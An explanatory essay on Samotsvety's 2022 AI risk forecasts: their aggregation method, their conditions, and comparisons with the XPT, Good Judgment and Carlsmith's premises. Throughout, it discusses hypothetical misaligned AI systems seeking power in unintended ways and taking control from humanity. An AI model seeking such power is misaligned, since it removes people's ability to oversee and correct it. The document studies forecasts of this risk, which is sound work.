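# Samotsvety's 2022 AI risk forecasts: what was asked, what was answered and how to compare the figures

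## The forecasters, their five questions and their answers

On 9 September 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety published answers to five questions about advanced AI in a short post titled *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*. The best-known answer is a "25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems take control from humanity while pursuing goals their makers did not intend. APS-AI is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term for AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

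The words after the comma make the figure a conditional probability, meaning the chance of one thing assuming that another holds. The forecasters had to assume only that no catastrophe comes before APS-AI does. They did not have to assume that APS-AI arrives, so the 25% already allows for the possibility that nobody builds it by 2100 and no takeover happens by then.

### The group

Samotsvety began with Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland. The three forecast as a team on CSET-Foretell, later INFER, a platform that scores people's probabilities for future events once the outcomes are known. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists them as first among teams in 2020 and 2021. Scores are relative to other entrants, and more negative is better. In 2021 the team scored −3.259, compared with −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for the platform's "Pro Forecasters".

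The founders then invited others, looking for very strong records of accuracy and sensible comments. Most came from the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, and a few from two other platforms, INFER and Metaculus. Some strong forecasters joined through social connections. Lifland, who wrote the September post, acknowledges that this tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement rank AI risk as the top priority.

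Eleven people answered the five questions. The post thanks ten of them by name, and Lifland is the eleventh. By 2023, four of the eleven were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

A few months later, Samotsvety (2023) cautioned in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* that this record came mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. No forecaster has yet been scored on a set of questions about 2100. The group also warned of selection effects, since members who already found AI important or interesting may have been more likely to take part.

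Most of the forecasters prepared by at least reading Carlsmith's long report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, though those short of time may only have skimmed it or watched a talk about it. The group went through the report section by section over a few weekly meetings. About five members had some limited AI expertise. Lifland's consisted of undergraduate research on adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool with doctored inputs) and a job at Ought, an organisation applying AI to open-ended reasoning.

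This is more preparation than most people do before estimating AI risk. But the eleven forecasters had worked together through a document written by someone worried about the risk, so their answers are not independent of one another.

### Where the questions came from

Two of the five questions go back to Lifland's *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), a critical review of William MacAskill's book on the long-term future. Lifland argued that MacAskill's 3% estimate of the risk of AI takeover this century was far too low. The review mentioned in passing that Samotsvety had discussed the Carlsmith report. Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism, but almost everyone seemed to give at least a 5% chance of power-seeking AI disempowering humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%.

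On 2 September the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked in the comments for the numbers on timelines and takeover. Lifland replied within the hour that the old data was poor. Some people had missed sessions, and the deadline had been 2070 instead of 2100. So Lifland surveyed the group again, and the new figures were published a week later.

The other three questions came from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had separately asked for forecasts on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The foundation defined AGI as AI that transforms the world about as much as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour would. Wildeford's second question used a related term, transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution.

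| Question | Aggregate, all eleven | Aggregate, the five not highly engaged in effective altruism before joining | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompted by Wildeford's comment* | | | |
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS-AI | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| TAI by 2100, barring a catastrophe before TAI | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| *From the FTX Foundation* | | | |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
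| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

The first and third rows give answers to similar but different questions. The 38% is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. It also covers every kind of existential catastrophe AI might cause, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, whether or not a misaligned takeover brings it about.

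### How eleven answers became one

Lifland combined the answers to each question by removing the highest and the lowest forecast and taking the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 25% chance is odds of 0.25/0.75, or one to three. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.

The real takeover forecasts are not public apart from the lowest and the highest. Here is an **invented** set of eleven with the same two ends:

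3, 8, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 45, 60 and 91.5%.

1. Drop the 3% and the 91.5%. Nine forecasts remain.
2. Turn each into odds: 0.087, 0.111, 0.176, 0.25, 0.333, 0.429, 0.538, 0.818 and 1.5.
3. Multiply the nine together, which gives about 0.00004, and take the ninth root, which gives about 0.325.
4. Turn the result back into a probability: 0.325/1.325, or about 24.5%.

The plain mean of all eleven forecasts is about 31%. Dropping the highest and lowest lowers it to 27.6%, which accounts for a little over half of the gap. The rest comes from working in odds.

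Samotsvety had used both steps before Lifland applied them to AI. In March 2022, when estimating the danger to London from a nuclear war, Samotsvety (2022) removed the lowest and highest forecasts, explaining that the outliers were extreme, and took the geometric mean of odds. There is therefore little reason to suspect that anyone chose the rule to get a particular answer on takeover, though this doesn't show that it is the best rule.

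*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the opposing case, using the example of two experts who put the same event at 10% and 1%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 3.2%, while the plain average of their probabilities is 5.5%. If you have no idea which expert to trust and treat them as equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is half of 10% plus half of 1%, which is the plain average.

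One objection to the plain average is that it barely responds to confidence at the low end. If the second expert had said 0.1%, a much stronger claim, the average would fall only from 5.5% to about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 3.2% to about 1%. That sensitivity seems useful to me when forecasters have all seen the same evidence and hedged sensibly, but the coin-toss argument for the plain average seems better when they have incompatible views of how AI will develop.

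[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "For people who have all looked at the same evidence and hedged sensibly, that sensitivity is a virtue. For people working from incompatible pictures of how AI will go, the coin-toss reasoning looks better."]

The choice of averaging method matters on takeover because the forecasters disagreed so much. The odds implied by 3% and 91.5% differ by a factor of about 350. The method barely matters when forecasts are closer together. For its January 2023 update, Samotsvety published eight individual forecasts of when AGI would arrive, under a new definition based on a Turing test. The answers for 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%. Their plain mean was 31%, and the geometric mean of odds gave 30%.

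A single figure also hides how the forecasts were spread. Take another invented group, again with 3% and 91.5% at the ends, but with four people at 5%, one at 25% and four at 68% in between. The rule gives 25%, but it would also give 25% if all nine people in between had said 25%. A reader who sees only the aggregate can't tell whether those nine agreed or split into two camps. Lifland did say that a few questions had one or two outliers at each end, with the other forecasts relatively close together, but didn't say which questions those were.

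Trimming hides something too. The person at 91.5% could have said 99.9% and the 25% would not have moved.

### The subgroup of five

Lifland calculated the second column of the table to ease worries about in-group bias. Most of these five forecasters had hardly engaged with effective altruism before joining Samotsvety. One shared its outlook without being involved, and several became more involved afterwards.

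Their takeover figure is 14%, which is about half the full group's when both are expressed as odds. Their figures for TAI and AGI by 2100 are slightly higher than the full group's, so the gap comes from their lower estimate of the chance that advanced AI ends badly.

This is easy to overstate, because dropping the highest and lowest of five forecasts leaves only three. If those three were 8, 14 and 23%, they would combine to 14%. If the third were 45% instead, and the dropped top forecast higher still, the aggregate would be about 18%. The five forecasters also belonged to the same group as everyone else, so they are a weak check on errors the whole group shared.

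### What the group did not publish

Samotsvety published only the lowest and highest individual forecasts for each of the five questions and gave no reasons, which Lifland attributed to the forecasters' lack of time. The individual forecasts published in January 2023 covered only the arrival of AGI. Outsiders therefore cannot recompute the 25% or see which step of the argument divided the forecaster at 3% from the one at 91.5%.

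The nearest thing to a published rationale is Lifland's own, in the book review. Lifland put a probability on each of six steps in Carlsmith's argument, from the feasibility of APS-AI through to a disempowerment of humanity that amounts to an existential catastrophe, and multiplied them:

0.8 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.35.

The review first gave 40% because Lifland had made a multiplication error. A reader caught it on 6 September, three days before the group's forecasts came out.

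Another commenter, titotal, found it suspicious that six such different questions all got answers between 75 and 95%, and asked whether Lifland was "just quantifying vibes". Lifland granted that this kind of forecasting always involves some of that, but answered that high numbers for each question are less surprising than they look, because the questions came from splitting up a claim that Carlsmith already took seriously and weren't chosen at random. Lifland kept the 35% estimate, but added that further thought and discussion could move it to anywhere between 10 and 90%.

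## Working out the event, deadline and condition behind each figure

To use a forecast of AI risk, you need to know what event it refers to, the deadline for that event, and what the forecasters had to assume. Samotsvety's two best-known figures differ on all three.

| | The 25% | The 38% |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Misaligned AI takeover | Any existential catastrophe from AI |
| Deadline | 2100 | None stated |
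| Assumption | No catastrophe before APS-AI | AGI arrives by 2070 |

### What counts as a takeover

Neither the September post nor Lifland's book review defines "takeover", though Lifland's use of the word in the review suggests a meaning. The review's 35% for misaligned AI takeover counts only disempowerment that amounts to an existential catastrophe, which is the last of Carlsmith's six steps. It therefore excludes a case in which AI systems seize control and then run a flourishing civilisation, even though that would be a takeover in the ordinary sense.

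The difference is tiny for Lifland, because leaving out the sixth step raises the product only from 35% to 37%. It would be larger for a forecaster who thinks rule by AI might well turn out fine. Nobody outside the group knows how the other ten read the question.

APS-AI does have a definition. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives such a system three properties:

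- Advanced capability: it beats the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, engineering, hacking and persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it has objectives, and it makes and carries out plans to reach them using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

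This requirement is easier to meet than it may sound, because an APS system can be very bad at most jobs as long as it is superb at a few that matter for gaining power.

Each of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument is conditional on the ones before it. The last column lists Lifland's answers to the same premises, with the deadline moved to 2100.

| Premise | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Carlsmith's running product | Lifland, by 2100 |
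|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 85% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 75% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 90% |
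| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 80% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% in April 2021 and raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, but did not intend either number to be relied on heavily. Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood, and changing the inputs from optimistic to pessimistic raised the product from about 1% to about 40%. The product is also a lower bound on the probability of this kind of catastrophe, because it could happen without every premise being true. For instance, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

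Lifland's 35% is almost seven times Carlsmith's original 5%, and the later deadline explains little of the difference. The extra thirty years mainly affect the first premise, which Lifland put at 80% and Carlsmith at 65%, a factor of 1.2. Most of the gap comes from the third and fifth premises, which together contribute a factor of almost four. Lifland thought it much more likely than Carlsmith did that safe systems would be hard to build, and that a trillion-dollar failure would become a complete loss of control.

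Samotsvety's survey asked for the probability of takeover as a single estimate. Carlsmith worries that people hesitate to give any premise in a long chain a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the total. Asking for a single estimate avoids this problem, but Carlsmith also notes that a forecaster who goes straight to the conclusion can lose sight of how many things have to happen for it to come true.

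### What "barring catastrophe" leaves out

The assumption behind the 25% is vaguer than the event, because Samotsvety wrote "catastrophe" without saying how bad it had to be. A nuclear war that ended industrial civilisation would surely count, but it is unclear whether a pandemic that killed 5% of humanity would.

The assumption also covers a longer period the later APS-AI arrives. If it arrives in 2045, the forecasters had to assume only that no catastrophe happens before then, but if nobody has built it by 2100, they had to assume that none happens before 2100. The 25% therefore includes futures without APS-AI, but only those that also avoid a catastrophe.

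Lifland's personal 35% estimate rests on a similar assumption. Lifland said this approach keeps things simple, and that people who estimate risks from other sources often set aside competing catastrophes too.

### What the 38% covers

In the 38% forecast, AGI means AI that changes the world as much as cheap replacements for all human labour would. Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund, the FTX Foundation's programme for improving humanity's long-term prospects, described that benchmark in more detail later that September. In his description, every job a human can do has a computer program that can do it equally well for $25 an hour or less, and there are companies made up entirely of AI managers and AI workers.

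The test is therefore how large a change AI causes. AI that transformed the economy could pass even if it couldn't do plumbing, while a highly capable system left unused in a laboratory would fail. AGI in this sense is close to TAI, though the two definitions could be met in different years.

Beckstead published the definition while announcing prizes for work that changed the Fund's mind about AI. Beckstead's own answer to a similar prize question was 15%, far below Samotsvety's 38%, but that question covered fewer kinds of catastrophe. It was about the chance that humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its potential *because it loses control of AGI*, given AGI by 2070. Samotsvety's forecast was for any existential catastrophe from AI. That would include a small group using advanced AI to seize lasting power, which the Fund listed as a separate problem from loss of control.

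The wider wording could account for some of the gap between 15% and 38%, but how much is uncertain. Lifland called catastrophes other than misaligned takeover "non-negligible", and guessed that several others in the group agreed, but gave most of the weight to takeover. If that weighting is typical of the group, most of the gap is real disagreement.

The 38% also has no deadline for the catastrophe, so it includes one in 2130 caused by AGI that arrived in 2065. The 25% does have a deadline, and a takeover in 2130 would come too late to count.

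Samotsvety noted that the Future Fund's questions, unlike the other two, did not assume that no catastrophe would come first. This makes little practical difference to the 38%, because if AGI has arrived by 2070, no earlier catastrophe was bad enough to prevent it.

### Converting the figures

**To an unconditional chance of takeover by 2100.** Suppose there is a 5 to 10% chance of a catastrophe before APS-AI, and that any such catastrophe rules out a takeover by 2100. Then the 25% applies only to the remaining 90 to 95% of futures:

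0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 24%, and 0.25 × 0.90 = 22.5%.

Samotsvety published no probability for an earlier catastrophe, but its other answers allow a rough estimate. The group gave 81% to TAI by 2100 assuming no prior catastrophe, and 73% to AGI by 2100 without that assumption. If TAI and AGI are the same thing, and a catastrophe would prevent both, the ratio of 73 to 81 implies about a 10% chance of catastrophe. The five forecasters who were not highly engaged in effective altruism before joining gave 86% and 77%, which implies about the same chance.

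It is only a hint. The highest answer on TAI was 99.5%, but no answer on AGI was above 80%. The forecaster who answered 99.5% either saw at least a one-in-five chance that a catastrophe would prevent AGI, thought AGI was harder to reach than TAI, or was inconsistent.

The other assumption is probably too strong, because a terrible war might delay advanced AI by a decade or two and still leave time for a takeover before 2100. That would move the unconditional figure back towards 25%. The correction is at most 2.5 percentage points, which is small compared with the range of individual answers, from 3% to 91.5%.

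**To a chance of takeover given that TAI arrives.** If a takeover by 2100 can happen only in a world where TAI has arrived by then, dividing gives the risk in those worlds:

0.25 / 0.81 ≈ 31%.

Lifland has done the same division. The division treats "before APS-AI" and "before TAI" as the same assumption, which seems harmless because Lifland's own probability hardly changed between the two kinds of AI. It also requires TAI to come before the seizure of power or at the same time. An APS system might conceivably seize power before AI had transformed the economy, but the seizure would itself change the world on that scale. For the subgroup of five, 14% divided by 86% gives about 16%.

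The 31% is more comparable to the 38% than the 25% is, because both assume that the technology arrives. They still differ in event and deadline, and one assumes arrival by 2100 and the other by 2070. So the seven-point gap doesn't measure the risk from catastrophes other than takeover.

Converting the 38% to an unconditional chance of catastrophe requires multiplying it by the probability of AGI by 2070, which the group never gave. That probability must lie between the group's 32% for AGI within 20 years (by 2042) and its 73% for AGI by 2100, so the unconditional chance is between about 12% and 28%.

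A straight line between those two dates gives about a 52% chance of AGI by 2070 and a product of about 20%. These figures are probably a little low, because the group weighted its forecast towards earlier dates, with 32 percentage points on the first 20 years and only 41 on the following 58. If the yearly chance of AGI, given that it hasn't yet arrived, stays constant after 2042, the chance of AGI by 2070 is about 56% and the product is about 21%.

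This figure is the estimated chance that AGI arrives by 2070 *and* AI causes an existential catastrophe at some point. It leaves out any catastrophe from AGI that arrives after 2070, so the total risk from AI must be higher. How much higher depends on how dangerous a later arrival would be, and the group gave no figure for that.

### Why the answers need not fit together

Lifland combined the eleven answers to each question separately, and separate averages don't follow the rules that a single person's probabilities do. All these conversions apply those rules to the aggregates, as though one person had given them.

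Take two invented forecasters. Ana gives TAI a 90% chance and takeover a 60% chance if TAI arrives, so 54% for takeover overall. Ben gives 50% and 10%, so 5% overall. Each is perfectly consistent. Now combine them with the geometric mean of odds:

| | Ana | Ben | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI arrives | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| Takeover, given TAI | 60% | 10% | 29% |
| Takeover | 54% | 5% | 20% |

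Dividing the combined 20% by the combined 75% gives about 27%, while combining the forecasters' direct answers gives 29%. The gap is wider with plain averages, where division gives 42% and the direct answers average 35%. The methods disagree because the forecaster who expects TAI also expects it to go badly, and averaging each question separately loses that connection.

Trimming adds to the problem, because Lifland may have kept the TAI answer of the person whose takeover answer he dropped. The 31% and the 20% are therefore rough estimates, and quoting them as Samotsvety forecasts would be misleading.

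### Lifland's 35% and 50%

Lifland's two figures from September 2022 are for differently worded events, though they can look like a sudden change of mind. In the book review, Lifland put misaligned takeover by 2100 at 35%. On 15 September, six days after the group's forecasts came out, Lifland put existential catastrophe from AI at about 50% in *Forecasting thread*, posting as elifland (2022).

The second figure comes with a breakdown by when AGI arrives:

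| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival then | Risk if it does | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.7% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |

The contributions add up to about 50%. The chances of arrival add up to exactly 100%, so Lifland assumed that AGI arrives eventually. There is no deadline, and the event is any existential catastrophe from AI.

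We can estimate how much of the gap this explains from Lifland's review, which put the probability of TAI by 2100 at 80%. If that figure also holds for AGI, then of the 38 percentage points of probability after 2060, 18 fall by 2100 and 20 fall later. At 45% risk, removing the later 20 takes off 9 points and leaves about 41%.

The broader event can plausibly explain the remaining gap of six points. Lifland separately estimated a 30% chance of catastrophe by Carlsmith's six steps by 2070, and about a 35 to 40% chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI by the same date, a difference of 5 to 10 points.

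So the change in the question is enough to explain the change in the number. Lifland may also have become more worried that week, but the figures are not evidence that he did. A commenter asked which definition of AGI the thread was using and got no reply.

### Takeover without extinction

Carlsmith's fifth premise is about who holds power, and the sixth is about whether losing it ruins the future. Neither requires anyone to die, although people often take "AI takeover" to mean that everyone does. Carlsmith compares humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, which still exist but have no say in how the world runs. AI systems could disempower people by killing them, but a system could also gain much of its power peacefully, by selling goods and services.

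Carlsmith gives the sixth premise 95% because a future that humans did not choose, shaped by systems with the wrong goals, would probably lose most of its value. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that such systems would build something good anyway, perhaps because intelligent agents tend to converge on similar aims. Carlsmith doubts that they would converge just because those aims were morally right.

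In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill a large fraction of humanity but thinks literal extinction is unlikely. Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and says moderate disagreement about the death toll shouldn't much affect what people do about the risk. Lifland's review was more pessimistic, with 90% confidence that more than nine in ten misaligned takeovers would either cause extinction or have practically the same effect by destroying humanity's potential. Including the second outcome lets Lifland treat a takeover as about as bad as extinction without predicting that everyone dies.

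In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave separate figures for an AI takeover (22%) and for most humans dying because of one (11%), so about half of takeovers would leave most people alive. Christiano also gave a 9% chance that most people die for other reasons around the arrival of powerful AI, such as more destructive wars, and a 15% chance that humanity wrecks its future in some other way, such as by creating a permanent dystopia. Added to the 22% for takeover, these give a 46% chance of an irreversibly ruined future within ten years of building powerful AI. Christiano warned readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer the same question with 66% one day and 33% the next.

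More than half of that 46% involves no takeover, and how much of the remainder counts as "from AI" is debatable. If AI speeds up weapons research and people then fight a war with the resulting weapons, some forecasters would blame the AI and others the war. Forecasters answering Samotsvety's 38% question had to make that choice themselves.

Samotsvety didn't ask about deaths, so turning its 25% into a chance of extinction requires a ratio from someone else. Using Christiano's 2023 ratio, the chance of a takeover in which most people die would be about 12%, and the chance of one in which everyone dies would be lower.

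## Comparing the figures with forecasts of human extinction

The biggest forecasting exercise that did ask about deaths was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It was under way when Samotsvety published. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their numbers. Rose Hadshar wrote up the AI results with the institute.

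Three other sets of numbers are worth comparing with these. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have estimated the probability of AI-caused catastrophes for years. In 2022 and 2023, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, asked some of its superforecasters about Carlsmith's argument. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what happened when sceptical and concerned forecasters spent eight weeks arguing with each other.

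| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Condition | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Misaligned AI takeover | 2100 | No catastrophe before APS-AI | Samotsvety |
| 38% | Any existential catastrophe from AI | None | AGI by 2070 | Samotsvety |
| 0.38% | AI causes extinction or leaves under 5,000 people | 2100 | None | XPT superforecasters |
| 3% | AI causes extinction or leaves under 5,000 people | 2100 | None | XPT AI experts |
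| 2.13% | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | None | XPT superforecasters |
| 12% | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | None | XPT AI experts |
| 3.99% | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | None | Metaculus users |
| 1% | Existential catastrophe by Carlsmith's six steps | 2070 | None | Good Judgment superforecasters |
| 6% | Extinction or drastically reduced potential, through loss of control of AGI | 2200 | AGI by 2070 | Good Judgment superforecasters |
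| 0.12% | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | None | Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters |
| 20% | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | None | Eleven concerned experts |

A reader of Samotsvety's post asked why its 25% was ten times the 2–2.5% on Metaculus, linking to Metaculus's Ragnarök series, which is about collapses in the world's population. The 3.99% in the table is the Metaculus figure that Hadshar compared with the XPT's. The Ragnarök questions later gave a 3.5% chance of losing more than 95% of the population by 2100, and Metaculus's busiest extinction question stood at 0.5%. Both figures cover all causes. Other Metaculus figures are higher. The Ragnarök community forecasts had earlier implied about 12%, and answers to a question about how the existential risk from AGI depends on when it arrives ranged from 9.3% to 50%.

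### How much the definitions explain

A takeover that killed few people would count towards Samotsvety's 25% and towards none of the XPT figures. A low XPT number and a high takeover number could therefore both be right, as long as takeovers are peaceful enough. Dividing one by the other gives the share that could be deadly:

2.13 / 25 ≈ 9%, and 0.38 / 25 ≈ 1.5%.

If the XPT superforecasters agreed with Samotsvety about the chance of takeover, their forecasts would imply that only about one takeover in twelve would kill a tenth of humanity within five years, and only one in 66 would cause extinction by 2100. These shares are upper limits, because XPT forecasters also counted deaths without any takeover. For example, one team wrote about overconfident militaries letting AI lead them into nuclear war.

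People who expect takeovers expect them to be deadlier than that. Christiano's figures imply that about half would kill most people, and Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25% if a takeover happens. Applying those ratios to Samotsvety's 25% gives roughly 12% and 6%, far above the superforecasters' 2.13% and 0.38%. Timing could explain some of the extinction gap, because a question that closes in 2100 leaves out later deaths. Greenblatt's estimate covers the 300 years after a takeover, and Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also model worlds where extinction comes long after AI has taken control.

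The tournament's most common argument against extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people would be logistically difficult, because it would require finding people even in remote places. One team thought an AI would have as little reason to hunt down villagers in remote Papua New Guinea as to exterminate raccoons. This is a good reason to put the probability of extinction well below that of takeover, but it doesn't affect the probability of takeover, since an AI could run the world and leave the villagers alone.

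The forecasts of the XPT's AI experts are much easier to reconcile with Samotsvety's than the superforecasters' are. If the takeover risk is 25%, the experts' 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction would mean that about half of takeovers kill at least a tenth of humanity and about one in eight end in extinction. Many people who worry about takeover would accept both ratios. Different definitions could explain the whole gap between Samotsvety and these experts, but only a small part of the gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters.

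A survey after the tournament also matched the condition behind Samotsvety's 38%, asking participants to assume AGI by 2070 under the same definition of AGI. The median superforecaster then gave extinction a 1% chance by 2100 and a 3% chance by 2200. The same superforecasters had given 0.225% by 2100 without assuming AGI, so doubt that AGI would arrive had lowered their earlier forecast. But 3% is still far below 38%, even allowing for extinction being a narrower event than the one Samotsvety forecast.

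### The closest match in wording

In September 2022, the month of Samotsvety's post, 21 superforecasters began reviewing Carlsmith's report premise by premise for Good Judgment, which classed ten of them as AI experts. They worked alone at first, then on a shared platform where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters could add forecasts. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023. Its final figures are the medians of everyone's latest answers. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, paid for the review through a $231,000 contract.

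One extra question is close to the one Samotsvety answered with 38%. Forecasters had to assume AGI by 2070 and estimate the chance that, by 2200, losing control of it would have either wiped out humanity or left its future potential "drastically curtailed". The superforecasters gave this 6%, while Beckstead answered nearly the same question with 15%.

The 38% still covers a little more, because it includes catastrophes without loss of control and has no deadline. The first difference disappears if we instead use the 31% chance of takeover in worlds with TAI, which is the rough conversion from earlier. Compared with the odds for a 6% chance, the odds are almost ten times as high for 38% and seven times as high for 31%.

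Another difference in definition is whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which is Carlsmith's sixth premise. The 21 reviewers split over it. Nine gave it a probability of 95% or more, eight gave it 20% or less, and the final median was 40%. If only 40% of such takeovers count as catastrophes, a 6% chance of catastrophe could correspond to a 15% chance of takeover, and the gap with Samotsvety's 31% shrinks to a factor of about 2. This is the most generous reading. It divides one median by another and assumes that every catastrophe in the 6% comes through a takeover.

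The first five premises avoid the issue because they stop at disempowerment. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, multiplies the superforecasters' medians for these premises and gets about 0.5% for full disempowerment by 2070. Almost everyone in Samotsvety had given the same event at least 5% when the group discussed the report. However, multiplying medians can underestimate the probability. The superforecasters' direct estimate for all six premises was 1%, five times the product of their medians.

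So the forecasts seem to differ by a factor of between five and ten, with 2.5 as the minimum. The disagreement is about how much harm powerful AI would do, not whether it is coming. The superforecasters gave APS-AI an 80% chance by 2070, against Carlsmith's 65%, and expected safe systems to be harder to build than he did. But they gave a trillion-dollar failure a 25% chance, against his 65%, and gave such a failure a 5% chance of growing into permanent disempowerment, against his 40%.

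Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters' estimates, because the written reviews hadn't been very persuasive and superforecasters have little track record on questions this far ahead. But Carlsmith accepted that anyone who would have become more worried after a high estimate has to become less worried after a low one.

### What happened when the two sides argued

Rosenberg and colleagues set up their project in April and May 2023 to find out why gaps like this persist. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned expert spent 31. The sceptics' forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the project's arguments.

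Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement doesn't seem to come from ignorance of the other side's case. The groups also agreed that AI would probably become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would beat human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

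Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, and some of it is about which event is being forecast. "Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or the collapse of civilisation, so a world where humans lived comfortably under AI rule would not count. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and very low wellbeing. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%.

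The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 that might reduce their disagreement. One of the best they found is expected to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

### Whose judgment to trust

Lifland had an answer ready in Samotsvety's September post, which ranks sources of AI risk forecasts by how much weight they deserve:

1. Individuals with great judgment who have spent a very long time on the subject, such as Carlsmith and the researcher Ajeya Cotra.
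2. Samotsvety's aggregates.
3. Aggregates of superforecasters.
4. AI specialists with great judgment who haven't spent as long on forecasting the risk. Lifland was least sure about these and could have put them as high as second.

Lifland gives little weight to all other sources, including Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers. He argues that Metaculus rewards shallow forecasts on huge numbers of questions, and that probably fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He also argues that most AI researchers don't see forecasting powerful AI as their job, and give incoherent answers.

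The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI supports the point about incoherence. The median answer was 5% for future AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but 10% for human inability to control AI causing the same outcome, which is only one way it could happen. The point about effort also fits parts of the XPT. Participants later described teammates who hardly took part, or who thought an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050.

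It doesn't fit Good Judgment's reviewers, who worked through Carlsmith's report and still arrived at 1%. Lifland's ranking also supports the 25% less than it might seem to, because he places Carlsmith above the group, and Carlsmith's figure for 2070 was "more than 10%".

Lifland's reasons for putting Samotsvety ahead of superforecasters are fairly weak. One is that the three founders took three of the top four places on INFER, and no superforecaster did better. Another is that a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, superforecasters put the chance that it wouldn't at 84%, when Lifland was at 55%. A commenter replied that anyone can find bad calls by a good group, and that a proper test would set the questions beforehand. Lifland agreed and said a tournament between the teams would be exciting.

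Effective altruism is the other obvious possible explanation for the gap. In the XPT, 42% of experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Samotsvety's forecast was 38%, but the five members who weren't highly engaged in effective altruism before joining the group gave 23%. Using their figure reduces the gap with Good Judgment's 6% from almost tenfold to just under fivefold, measured in odds. The remaining gap must have another cause, unless those five picked up the movement's ideas through the group. The link also doesn't show which caused the other, since people who decide that AI is dangerous have a reason to join the movement.

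Nuño Sempere, Samotsvety's co-founder and one of the eleven forecasters, argues in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) that a small, clever community has spent years building the case that AGI is dangerous, while no community has spent as long building the case against, because people who find the idea silly go and do something else. Anyone who weighs the published arguments will therefore find the case for danger stronger, whether or not it's right. A Samotsvety member whom Sempere quotes compares this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders have a reply to every common objection.

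The same member conceded that defenders of evolution once had that advantage over creationists, and they were right. So the argument is a reason to distrust the feeling of having won a debate, but not a way to estimate the probability. Sempere's own estimate for doom was about 10%, well below the group's figure but above Good Judgment's.

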